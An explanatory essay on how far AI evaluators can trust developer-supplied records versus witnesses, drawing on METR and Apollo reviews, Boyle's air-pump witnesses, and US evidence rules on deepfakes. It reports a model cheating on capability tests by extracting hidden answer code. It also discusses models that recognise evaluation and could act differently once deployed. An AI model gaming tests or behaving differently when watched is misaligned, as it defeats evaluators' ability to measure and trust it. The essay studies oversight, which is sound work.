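# Trusted witnesses and recorded evidence in third-party AI evaluation

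## What a record shows and what a witness adds

In third-party AI evaluation, an organization outside the company that built an AI system tests the system or checks the company's claims about it. Suppose a developer says its new model will not help anyone break into a computer network, and an outside evaluator asks for evidence. The developer hands over 200 transcripts of testers' exchanges with the model, and the model refuses in every one. How much the evaluator should believe the claim depends on whether each transcript is genuine, whether the 200 are all the relevant ones, whether they came from the model customers use, and whether refusals in these tests support the claim at all.

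A record, or artifact, is anything stored that someone offers as evidence of what a system did, such as a transcript, test score, server log, photograph or sensor reading. A witness is a person or body that had direct access to an event or a system and vouches for what it found. Access covers what an evaluator may see, query, copy and ask about, for how long, and with whose permission. In AI, that permission usually comes from the developer. The 2026 study *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

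### Four questions about a clean record

Whether a record is genuine depends mostly on its provenance, meaning where it came from and who held it before it was used. A transcript is a text file, and anyone with permission to edit it can change an answer without leaving a visible mark. The evaluator in the example knows only that the developer sent the files.

Completeness is harder to check, because every item in a misleading set can pass inspection. The 200 refusals may be all the transcripts there are, or the best 200 out of 2,000. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provided a small example in early 2026 when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage. To show that the model's abilities were limited, Anthropic cited a staff survey in which 0 of 16 people believed it could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The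 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed to the fuller account in the system card, the technical document Anthropic published about the model. Three people had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. "0 of 16" was an accurate count of the final answers, but METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on anyone.

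The evaluator also has to know which system the records describe. Developers update their models often, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that a finding about one version needs to be reassessed whenever an updated version goes into use. Matching the version may be difficult even with a willing developer. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, repeating a developer's test can require a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which evaluators often cannot get. Sometimes evaluators want a version other than the final one. OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without safeguards, which is suited to testing the worst the model could do but not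 whether its safeguards work.

Records that are genuine, complete and from the right system may still fail to support the claim. In a 2025 policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) tells policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions whose results people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum similarly questions whether "capture the flag" contests, in which a model has to break into a practice system to find a hidden string, measure skill at attacking real networks or only at solving puzzles.

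METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how wide this gap can get. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded the runs with cheating. METR had run the tests itself, so forgery was not the problem, but it still did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

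Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research (2026), another outside evaluator, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could look harmless in testing and behave differently once deployed. Even an accurate transcript of such a model's test may show only how it behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

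How many of these questions an outsider can settle depends on access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort audits into four assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks to a few months, mostly by querying the model remotely, and accept the company's statements "largely at face value". At the next level, they spend months reviewing the company's documents and rerun a sample of its tests, which can catch cherry-picked results. They also check that the model they audit is the deployed one, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the third and fourth levels address deliberate deception, and the authors judged in January 2026 that neither was yet feasible. They called the lowest level the peak of current practice. On that scale, an evaluator following the best practice of the time could test whether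 a model had dangerous abilities but could not rule out a forged file.

### The argument for witnesses, and its weak step

One argument is that because anyone who controls a record can fabricate it, oversight must rely not on records but on the evaluators' access and the reputation they stand to lose. Reputation may be informal, or it may take the form of accreditation, a higher body's formal recognition that an evaluator is competent and independent. Courts faced an older version of the problem when they had to decide whether a photograph could serve as evidence without a person to vouch for it. The argument already has supporters in AI. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier AI company to let independent evaluators work inside it.

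The weakness in relying on a witness is that they may have seen only the records. If so, forged records that fool the public would also fool the witness, whose trusted name would then make the forgery more credible.

Evaluators rely on the developer's word, and METR is unusually open about how much. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the private evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR also had Anthropic fill in an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the assumptions behind METR's conclusion, and could not publish the answers. It had used a similar list with OpenAI, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its results on GPT-5 were not misleading. After its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR relied partly on test scores supplied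 by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

Answers like these are stronger evidence than a press release. To give a false one, someone has to tell a specific lie to an expert who may ask a follow-up question, and other employees may know the truth. In the 2025 review, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. But the answers still come from the audited party, the company whose claims are being examined.

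### Generating facts and analysing evidence

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. An evaluator generates facts by finding out something new about a system, for instance by testing it for dangerous abilities or trying to break into the company's network. An evaluator analyses evidence by working out what the known facts imply about risk. Shlegeris counts METR's capability tests as fact generation and its review of Anthropic's sabotage report as evidence analysis.

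He thinks the two jobs need different skills, and he finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* so often combine them. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by having a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists for particular tests. That settles who signs the audit, but it does less to bring the signer closer to the facts, which is what matters for the argument about witnesses. Shlegeris expects that in the period of greatest risk outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest, so an analyst will be several steps removed from whoever established any given fact. If he is right, the weak step will be a normal part of an evaluator's work.

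Analysis from documents can still be useful. METR caught the "0 of 16" problem by reading a second, publicly available document. But if both documents were false, an analyst could not discover that by reading.

Shlegeris also describes "evidence-laundering", in which an evaluator publishes a conclusion that relies on private facts without stating them in the report. He doesn't mean the term as an insult and expects to replace it. A more neutral name is "a conclusion from undisclosed evidence". "Based on private facts, things look ok" would count, but stating a fact that readers have to take on trust would not. The private facts may belong to the company, such as details of how it trains its models, or to the evaluator, such as test questions it wants to keep from developers.

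METR's Opus 4.6 review includes two objections that METR withdrew after Anthropic responded privately. The first was that Anthropic could have checked its transcripts of impossible tasks to see whether the model writes down its reasoning when it decides to cheat. Anthropic replied that the model generally does, and METR told readers this. The second concerned Anthropic's report that the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know the cause, and Anthropic explained it, but the explanation is not in the review.

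Only the second case is a conclusion from undisclosed evidence. In the first, though, METR was passing on Anthropic's description of transcripts, and nothing in METR's account suggests that it read them. Shlegeris's test sorts reports by what the reader can see. It doesn't cover how the witness learned what they report, and a report can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the other.

Undisclosed evidence can also count against the company. Private information about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training led METR to say that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the new one. METR flags where its text relies on such information, and says that the redacted passages did not greatly influence its conclusions.

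### How much a witness should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on the difference between a witness who looked and a witness who read. Its odds form is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds of a claim *H* after seeing evidence *E* equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of *E* if *H* is true divided by the probability of *E* if *H* is false.

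In this invented example, a reader starts with odds of 4:1 (80%) that a safety claim is true. If the claim is true, the developer will produce a clean record with probability 0.95. If it is false, the probability is still 0.6, because the tests may miss the problem, or somebody may select the good transcripts or forge them. An independent witness, who examines the system directly, gives a favourable report with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false.

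| What the reader has | Latest likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | – | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| A clean record | 0.95 / 0.6 ≈ 1.58 | 6.3 : 1 | 86% |
| The record, plus an independent witness | 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75 | 30 : 1 | 97% |
| The record, plus a witness who read only that record | about 1 | 6.3 : 1 | 86% |
| The record, plus a witness who is equally likely to be either kind | 0.95 / 0.575 ≈ 1.65 | 10.5 : 1 | 91% |

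The clean record raises confidence in the claim only slightly, because it is nearly as likely to appear when the claim is false. The independent witness raises it much more, but multiplying the odds by 4.75 is legitimate only if the witness's errors are independent of the record's. A witness who read the same clean file will report that it is clean whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio is close to 1. A more careful witness who sometimes spots tampering in the file might report favourably 95% of the time for a true claim and 90% for a false one, which would raise confidence from 86% to 87%.

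In the last row of the table, the reader does not know which kind of witness this is. The same favourable report from the same respected organisation raises the reader's confidence to only 91%, when it could have raised it to 97%. Readers can tell which row applies if the evaluator says exactly what it examined.

Completeness matters for witnesses as well as records. Suppose the developer quietly hires five independent witnesses and publishes one favourable report. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one of the five reports favourably is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to roughly 1.5, and the reader's confidence in the claim should rise only to about 90%. It therefore matters whether outsiders know that an evaluation is under way. Anthropic held a general veto over publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that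 the review was happening, so outsiders would have been able to tell if a report was missing.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such a gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. This would remove the incentive to hide bad news. Shlegeris points out that a rating that assumes the worst is no longer the evaluator's best guess, and that insiders who know better can dismiss it. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI developers on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

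## The early Royal Society: gentlemen who watched experiments

In 1660 Robert Boyle, a rich son of the Earl of Cork, published 43 experiments on air that hardly any of his readers could check. The experiments used an air-pump, an expensive and unreliable machine that sucked the air out of a glass globe. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, a history of the dispute that followed, Shapin and Schaffer (1985) could trace fewer than ten pumps of Boyle's kind in the 1660s, and a couple of those are doubtful. People without access to a pump had to rely on other people's reports of what happened inside the globe. Boyle and his colleagues at the Royal Society, which formed in London that November, had to decide whose reports to trust.

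The Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, is usually translated as "on no man's word". The historian Keith Thomas pointed out in the London Review of Books in 1994 that its members depended on other people's testimony as much as anyone before them. A reader objected that the phrase comes from a line of Horace about not swearing loyalty to any master, which is closer to what the Society did.

### Making a fact

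When Boyle had the pump built, there was one experiment he wanted to try more than any other. He filled a three-foot glass tube with mercury and stood it upside down in a dish of mercury, where the column settled at about 29 inches. He then lowered the whole apparatus into the globe, sealed the joints and started pumping. Each stroke of the piston drew some air out of the globe into a brass cylinder and then pushed it out into the room. The mercury sank, and after about a quarter of an hour of pumping it stopped roughly an inch above the level in the dish. Boyle concluded that air pressure had been holding the column up, and he attributed the remaining inch to a small leak.

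He quickly repeated the trial in front of witnesses and printed the names of three of them, the mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren. As Shapin and Schaffer show, he took his reason for wanting several witnesses from the criminal courts, where one witness could not convict a man of murder but two ordinarily could. He argued that each testimony was only probable, but that together they might amount to "a moral certainty". Thomas Sprat, the Society's first historian, asked why anyone should doubt 60 or 100 witnesses to an experiment when two or three were enough in matters of life and property. Robert Hooke, who had done most of the work of building the pump, drew up a rule that some of those present should sign the register of each experiment, though this does not prove that people regularly signed.

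In the earlier invented example, the independent witness multiplied the odds of a claim by 4.75. Two such witnesses would multiply them by about 23, provided that they also made their mistakes independently of each other. Wallis, Ward and Wren could check one another on whether the mercury had dropped, since each watched it himself. They were much less useful as a check on whether the pump leaked, because all three were looking at the same pump.

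### Readers as witnesses

The room could hold only so many witnesses. Boyle hoped that readers would build pumps and repeat the trials, but in a sequel he admitted that in five or six years he had heard of only one or two other working pumps. He had more success with "virtual witnessing", Shapin's (1984) term in *Pump and Circumstance* for writing a report so detailed that readers can picture the experiment and feel no need to watch or repeat it.

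Boyle therefore wrote at great length, and apologised for it. His engravings show a particular pump, with shading and cut-away parts, and one shows a dead mouse in the globe. He left a visible gap on the page between his account of what had happened and what he thought it meant. He also reported failures. Two polished marble discs will stick together when pressed face to face, and Boyle expected them to fall apart once he had pumped the air away. They stayed together, and he published that result too, again blaming the leak.

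Boyle's admissions of failure addressed doubts about whether his reports were complete. They suggested that he was not hiding inconvenient results, but could not prove it. Shapin and Schaffer note that no report can include every circumstance, so Boyle still chose which mishaps his readers heard about. A patient liar could have written a similar book, so readers who accepted the experiments because of how Boyle described them were trusting his honesty.

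### Who counted

Boyle wanted witnesses to know the subject and report honestly. A professor's knowledge was fairly easy to judge. To judge honesty, according to Shapin's later book *A Social History of Truth* (1994), people looked mainly at social position. A gentleman had enough money not to need to lie, and calling him a liar could lead to a duel. Wintroub (2019), in *The pharmakon of ‘If’*, a retrospective on that book, writes that gentlemen thought the poor and women unreliable because both depended on other people. The modern argument for auditors who do not depend on the client's fee is similar, but it does not rely on social rank.

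People without social standing could rely on the support of people who had it. When the Delft draper Antoni van Leeuwenhoek reported swarms of tiny animals in pond water, he got eight respected locals to back him. They were mainly clergymen and lawyers, and none had any technical expertise. Their support was good evidence that Leeuwenhoek was respectable, but it is less clear how much evidence it gave for his claims about the animals.

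The people who handled the equipment mostly did not count as witnesses. Historians know the names of only two of the assistants in Boyle's London laboratory, though Shapin estimates that between two and six were at work on a busy day. They made apparatus, carried out trials and sometimes wrote the accounts of them. Boyle, whose health was delicate, sent a servant out into the cold to observe one experiment on freezing water and report back. He sometimes put his name to successful results that only a servant had seen. When a trial went wrong, he could blame his assistants without insulting anyone of high social rank.

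Thomas thinks the chapter on these assistants is brilliant but that Shapin overstates the privilege of gentlemen. Writers of the time associated honesty with simple people as often as with grand ones, and courtiers were notorious flatterers. In one of Shapin's examples, about the pressure of deep water, divers said they felt no extra weight, while a mathematician reported that pewter bottles came up from the sea with their sides crushed. Boyle believed the mathematician. Shapin attributes this to class prejudice, but Thomas replies that Boyle gave plausible reasons and was right.

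Other historians trace the witness rules to the law. They argue that English courts had long distinguished matters of fact from matters of law and preferred first-hand testimony from credible people, and that the experimenters adopted these practices. The difference matters because questioning a gentleman's word is an insult, whereas courts question witnesses routinely. Both accounts are probably partly right. Boyle's comparison with a murder trial supports the legal account, as does his demand that witnesses be knowledgeable as well as honest, while his treatment of his servants fits Shapin's account better.

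### Hobbes at the door

The political philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked the arrangement in his dialogue *Dialogus physicus* in August 1661. He asked why only about fifty men attended the Society's meetings, and had its spokesman in the dialogue admit that the meeting place was not public. Hobbes wrote that whoever was master of the place could turn the fifty into a hundred. He had the facts roughly right. Shapin and Schaffer report that in December 1660 the Society had limited itself to 55 members, plus anyone of the rank of baron or above. By May 1663 it had 115 members.

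If the people running an experiment also choose who watches it, agreement among the watchers is weaker evidence than it looks. Hobbes added that even the members might not all have seen each result at the same time. If they hadn't, some were relying on the others' reports, which he thought were not very different from any other testimony.

Hobbes's technical objection was that the pump leaked and always would. The leather ring around the piston could not touch the brass at every point, pulling the piston would stretch the cylinder slightly, and any hard grit would hold a gap open. The seal might keep out "straw and feathers", he wrote later, but not air. He argued that what Boyle called a vacuum was a globe full of violent wind, which killed the animals inside it. He denied that the witnesses had been looking at a space without air, but he did not accuse them of lying about what they saw.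 Fifty honest gentlemen could swear that the mercury had dropped and the animals had died.

Boyle replied in 1662. He had already conceded that the pump leaked somewhat, and by "vacuum" he meant only a space with almost no air in it. His new design kept the cylinder under water, and he challenged Hobbes to explain how air got past a submerged piston. He guessed that Hobbes would say it came through the water, and said that no rational man had to believe this on Hobbes's word alone. He also pointed out that Hobbes had disputed his interpretations but none of his matters of fact. Shapin and Schaffer observe that the changes to the pump were the ones needed to meet Hobbes's criticisms, so Hobbes, the Society's most hostile critic, probably helped to improve its best-known instrument.

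Boyle's answer on access was weaker. He said he had given the Society his pump because it had proposed to repeat his results rather than take them on trust. He noted that Hobbes's patron, the Earl of Devonshire, was a member. He also thought that people who criticised experiments ought to perform them too. Hobbes could hardly do that without a pump, and the one in London was in Gresham College, where the men he was criticising decided who came in. An AI researcher is in much the same position when a developer denies them access.

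### The water that would not fall

Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch mathematician and astronomer, had watched air-pump trials in London in the spring of 1661 and built his own pump in Holland that autumn, so Boyle could not treat him as an outsider. In December Huygens put an upside-down tube of water into the pump's globe and pumped out the air. Ordinary water fell, as Boyle's theory predicted. But when Huygens first removed the dissolved air from the water, the column stayed up until he let in a bubble. Historians call this effect "anomalous suspension".

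Huygens took the suspended water as a sign that his pump was better than Boyle's, while Boyle thought the pump was worse and had left enough air in the globe to hold the water up. To find out who was right, they needed to know what a good pump does to purged water, but they could learn that only from a pump they already knew to be good. The sociologist H. M. Collins calls this circle the "experimenters' regress".

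Boyle and Huygens argued by letter for more than a year. Boyle wanted Huygens to put a gauge in the globe to measure the remaining air. Huygens answered that he had done the experiment more than thirty times and had used small bladders to measure it. No pump in England produced the effect in 1662. Hooke, the only person who could get the Society's pump to work well in those years, took up the problem that winter, but the machine kept leaking. Robert Moray, who relayed the letters, wondered at one point whether Dutch water was different.

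Huygens came to London in the summer of 1663. His first attempt with the Society's pump failed, even though he agreed that it was airtight. The experiment worked about a week later. Henry Power, a physician who took part in the July trials, noted that it took at least two days to get the bubbles out of the water. Later that summer Huygens saw the experiment succeed two or three times in a seven-foot tube, with Boyle and the Society's president, Lord Brouncker, watching.

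For a year and a half, some of the best experimenters in Europe had a written description of the effect, and for part of that time a diagram of the pump, but they could not reproduce the effect until Huygens was in the room. Shapin and Schaffer also found nobody who built a version of Boyle's pump from the text alone. Otto von Guericke in Germany and the Accademia del Cimento in Florence both had full written accounts, and neither built one. Someone who had worked a good pump knew things that the reports left out, and could tell whether an experiment had failed because the pump was faulty or because the claim was false.

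Boyle accepted that the water had stayed up but still suspected leftover air, since nobody had used a gauge. That autumn he and Brouncker got purged mercury to stand at least 52 inches high in the open air without a pump, so a leak could not be the whole explanation. Boyle decided that his theory was insufficient rather than false. Although he had rules for reporting awkward results, he never published an account of this one.

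Historians disagree about what made such results into facts. Shapin and Schaffer stress agreement within a community that had learned how to reach it. In their introduction to the 2011 reissue, they quote the historian Dominique Pestre's objection that the lasting victory of experiment suggests a lasting reason, perhaps that it works so well on the physical world. The Huygens affair gives Pestre some support, because the water stayed up in front of men who had spent many months explaining it away.

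Schuster argues in *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the ‘Origin of Modern Science’* that Boyle accepted or rejected reports according to his theories, and that his good manners were mostly presentation. Schuster's best example is a project, begun in 1679, in which Hooke set out to show the Society that melted metals penetrate each other and so form a denser mixture. A mixture of tin and lead came out less dense than his theory required. Hooke remarked that the result challenged Archimedes, and the Fellows dropped it because it didn't fit, even though it had been witnessed. That may sometimes be sensible, but it means a signed register was never enough to settle a question.

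### Mary Toft's rabbits

Huygens wanted Boyle to see exactly how his experiment worked, but witnesses have a harder time with someone who is trying to fool them. In the autumn of 1726 Mary Toft, a poor woman from Godalming in Surrey, appeared to give birth to pieces of rabbits. John Howard, a surgeon and man-midwife from nearby Guildford, delivered many of the pieces and wrote to eminent men in London. Nathaniel St André, a surgeon to the royal household, came to see for himself, along with Samuel Molyneux, secretary to the Prince of Wales and a Fellow of the Royal Society. Within hours of arriving, St André had delivered a piece too, and he later vouched for the births in a pamphlet.

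By Boyle's standards these were excellent witnesses. They had relevant knowledge and good positions, they were in the room, and they put their names to what they saw. But Toft had hidden the pieces inside her body before the doctors examined her, so they all honestly reported the same staged event, and ten more surgeons at the bedside would have added almost nothing. St André believed in the births even after he dropped a piece of rabbit lung into water and it floated. This was a sign that the animal had breathed air, which an unborn rabbit cannot do.

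Cyriacus Ahlers, another surgeon from the royal household, took some specimens away and found hay, straw and corn in the droppings. At the end of November the doctors moved Toft to a London bathhouse and kept her under constant watch, and the births stopped. Then a porter there, whose word would not have carried much weight at Gresham College, told a magistrate that Toft's sister-in-law had asked him to smuggle in a rabbit. Toft confessed on 7 December, after a physician threatened her with a painful operation and only days after St André's pamphlet had come out.

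## Courts: when a photograph needs a person to vouch for it

A magistrate could question the people around Mary Toft about what they had seen and checked, but nobody can question a photograph. As photographs reached American courtrooms in the second half of the nineteenth century, most judges came to treat them like maps and sketches, which witnesses could use to illustrate their testimony. Someone who had seen the place or event swore that the picture was a fair and accurate likeness. Lawyers call this the pictorial-testimony theory.

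The witness did not have to be the photographer or know anything about cameras. If a neighbour testified that a gate was open, the photograph could show the jury which gate and how far it was open, but in strict theory it could not prove anything the neighbour had not seen. The jury was relying on the neighbour's word, so the opposing lawyer could challenge the photograph by questioning the neighbour's eyesight, memory or honesty.

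Courts also learned early that people fake photographs. In 1869 prosecutors in New York accused the photographer William Mumler of swindling customers with portraits in which dead relatives appeared as pale figures behind the sitter. Other photographers described several ways to produce such a picture, but nobody had caught Mumler using any of them. The magistrate suspected trickery but let him go, because the prosecution had shown how someone could fake the portraits but had not shown that Mumler did so.

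### Cameras with nobody watching

When doctors began bringing X-ray plates to court in the 1890s, no witness could confirm from memory what the plates showed, because no one had seen the fracture itself. Automatic cameras raised the same difficulty. In *State v. Tatum* (1961), a shop in Washington State had used a Regiscope, a machine that photographed a cheque and the person cashing it at the same moment. The clerk could not remember the customer, but she recognised the shop in the background, and a distributor explained how the machine worked. The state's supreme court accepted the photograph.

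In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), a federal appeals court went further and accepted film of a bank robbery that no witness could check against memory. The robbers had shut the bank's staff in the vault before the camera started. The prosecution called people who had not seen the robbery but could describe how the camera worked, who removed the film, who held it afterwards and how they developed it. Under what is called the silent-witness theory, a recording can prove things no person saw if the party offering it shows that the process that produced it is reliable.

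The name is slightly misleading, because people still testified in *Taylor*, but they vouched for the camera rather than the event. A technician who loads film days before a robbery knows nothing about the robbery itself. That makes the technician a poor witness by Boyle's standards, but it also means they have no version of the robbery to favour. The theory assumes that nobody could easily have made a convincing fake between the robbery and the trial, which was reasonable for bank film in 1976.

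### What the federal rules require

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal courts and which many states have copied, allow both theories. Rule 901(a) sets the standard for authentication, which means showing that an item is what its proponent (the party offering it) claims it is. The standard is low, because the proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. The jury then decides whether it is.

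Rule 901(b) lists ways to meet that standard. Under 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can testify that the item is what the proponent claims, as the neighbour did with the gate. Under 901(b)(9), the proponent can describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result, as the prosecution did with the bank camera.

One complaint about 901(b)(9) is that it confuses authenticity with reliability. A printout may really have come from a breathalyser and still be wrong. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a study of federal court opinions from 2020 to April 2026, reports that the rule-makers discussed this problem in an October 2025 memo. In it, they warned that abolishing 901(b)(9) could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

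Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since December 2017, let a signed certificate from a qualified person replace the live witness if the other side gets notice and a chance to object. Rule 902(13) covers the output of an electronic system, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a phone, disk or file. An examiner usually checks such a copy with a hash, a long number that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so an original and a copy with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

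Matching hashes show only that the copy is identical to what was on the device when it was copied. If somebody puts a forged video on a phone on Monday and an examiner copies the phone on Tuesday, the hashes will match. Cryptographic signing of AI logs is meant to lock the contents closer to the moment of creation. An AI developer that gave an evaluator 200 hand-picked transcripts could get every one of them certified by matching hashes.

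A court may also accept a recording without an eyewitness or a known process behind it. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes *State v. Amyda*, a recent Iowa Supreme Court case about a video of a man sexually abusing a woman while she slept. The police never found the device that made the video and could not trace its digital history. The woman did not remember the events, but she recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that these details were enough to authenticate the video. The defendant's lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes (convincing AI-made fakes of real people or events) but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video.

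### The draft rule on deepfakes

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) points out that any member of the public can now make a deepfake with little effort or expense. The committee, a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) to deal with AI fabrications. Under the draft, a party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is one. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

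This draft rule on forged recordings reduces the weight given to witnesses. The committee warns in its explanatory note that testimony from a witness with knowledge, the 901(b)(1) route, will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because the witness may sincerely believe a fake is real. That makes sense for someone who recognises a voice on a recording of a call they never heard. But it seems too sweeping for someone who watched the event and confirms that the video matches, since their testimony would be good evidence even without the video. The pictorial-testimony theory depended on this distinction, which the note omits.

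The draft relies more on a file's history. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge. They include odd metadata (data stored with a file about when and how it was made), a missing original, gaps in the chain of custody, and the proponent's known use of AI tools. The commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, counts at most two that concern what a person can see or hear in the item itself, and infers that whoever holds a file's history will have the advantage.

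Under the draft rule, the prosecution in *Amyda* might have had to do more to authenticate its video. It had only a copy and no digital history, and both gaps are close to items on Capra's list. The defendant might therefore have got past the rule's first step, and the woman's recognition of her room would then have counted for less. A judge could still have found the video authentic on all the evidence.

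There is little evidence so far that courts need to act soon. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a January 2026 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, only 15 reported that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Brinsa objects that a survey of challenges misses fakes that nobody noticed. He describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings, but the case shows how someone investigators trust can get false evidence into court.

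Examining a file more closely may not do much to show whether it is AI-made. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee at a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 that she doubts there will be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the newest synthetic media from the real thing. Both have worked on labelling systems that record where a file came from, so they may favour provenance over detection. But independent work also suggests that detection is difficult. *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) describes a free detector, built by a Canadian team, in which several algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-made. The team's co-director, Maura Grossman, had tried it on two real-life cases, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful.

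### Machine output without an expert

The committee has also drafted a Rule 707, which addresses the risk of error in evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system. An expert who relies on an AI tool must already show under Rule 702 that the method is reliable, but a police officer who "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition program and reads out the match may not have to. Rule 707 would apply the expert standard to the output itself.

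The version the committee discussed in May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft's note lists what a judge should ask about, and some of it is close to what an AI evaluator would want to know, including which records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether those bodies and the opposing party can get access to it. Under this draft, a court could count a developer's refusal to give outsiders access against the developer's product.

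The committee thinks the rule against hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside court, probably doesn't apply to AI output. It reasons that the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks American rules are mostly adequate, even against AI forgeries. But he thinks no rule squarely stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it, and he looks to hearsay law for the solution.

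Neither proposal had become a rule by the start of December 2026. Rule 707 was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records more than 70 written comments, and many commenters thought the original draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May the committee decided to consult technical experts before going further, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest effective date for any version more than three years away. The committee has kept 901(c) in reserve so it can move quickly if deepfake disputes become common. In October it discussed a revised draft that it had not approved. Interest seems to have faded since then, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

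### Do recordings keep witnesses honest?

If recordings become easy to forge, courts could in principle go back to relying on people. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini gives a reason to doubt that testimony would then be as reliable as it was when recordings could be trusted. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people's testimony, and Rini argues that recordings regulate it. Sometimes a recording corrects a false statement. More often, people speak more carefully because they know a recording might contradict them. She calls this role an "epistemic backstop".

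When recordings can be forged, a speaker may gain from lying even if nobody has forged anything. Suppose a speaker gains 1 from a lie and loses 10 if exposed, and there is a 20% chance of a recording that exposes the lie. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than the gain, so lying isn't worthwhile. Now suppose the speaker can successfully dismiss the recording as fake 60% of the time. The expected loss falls to 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.8, which is less than the gain, so lying becomes worthwhile.

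Rini's argument depends on recordings being independent of testimony. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* explains her view that a camera feels like an extension of the viewer's own eyes. Viewers can notice things the person filming missed, and they don't have to trust that person. Realistic deepfakes would make viewers depend on the honesty of whoever made the video.

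Joshua Habgood-Coote, another philosopher, disagrees about why people trusted recordings. He thinks their trust always depended on social practices, such as norms about how to make, edit and label a picture, and on people who enforced those norms. People faked photographs long before deepfakes. Mumler was selling ghost photographs in the 1860s, and in the 1920s the New York *Evening Graphic* ran composite pictures of news events its photographers had not been able to shoot. Photography survived as evidence, so Habgood-Coote is sceptical of predictions of an "epistemic apocalypse" and of the idea that better detection technology is the only way to prevent one.

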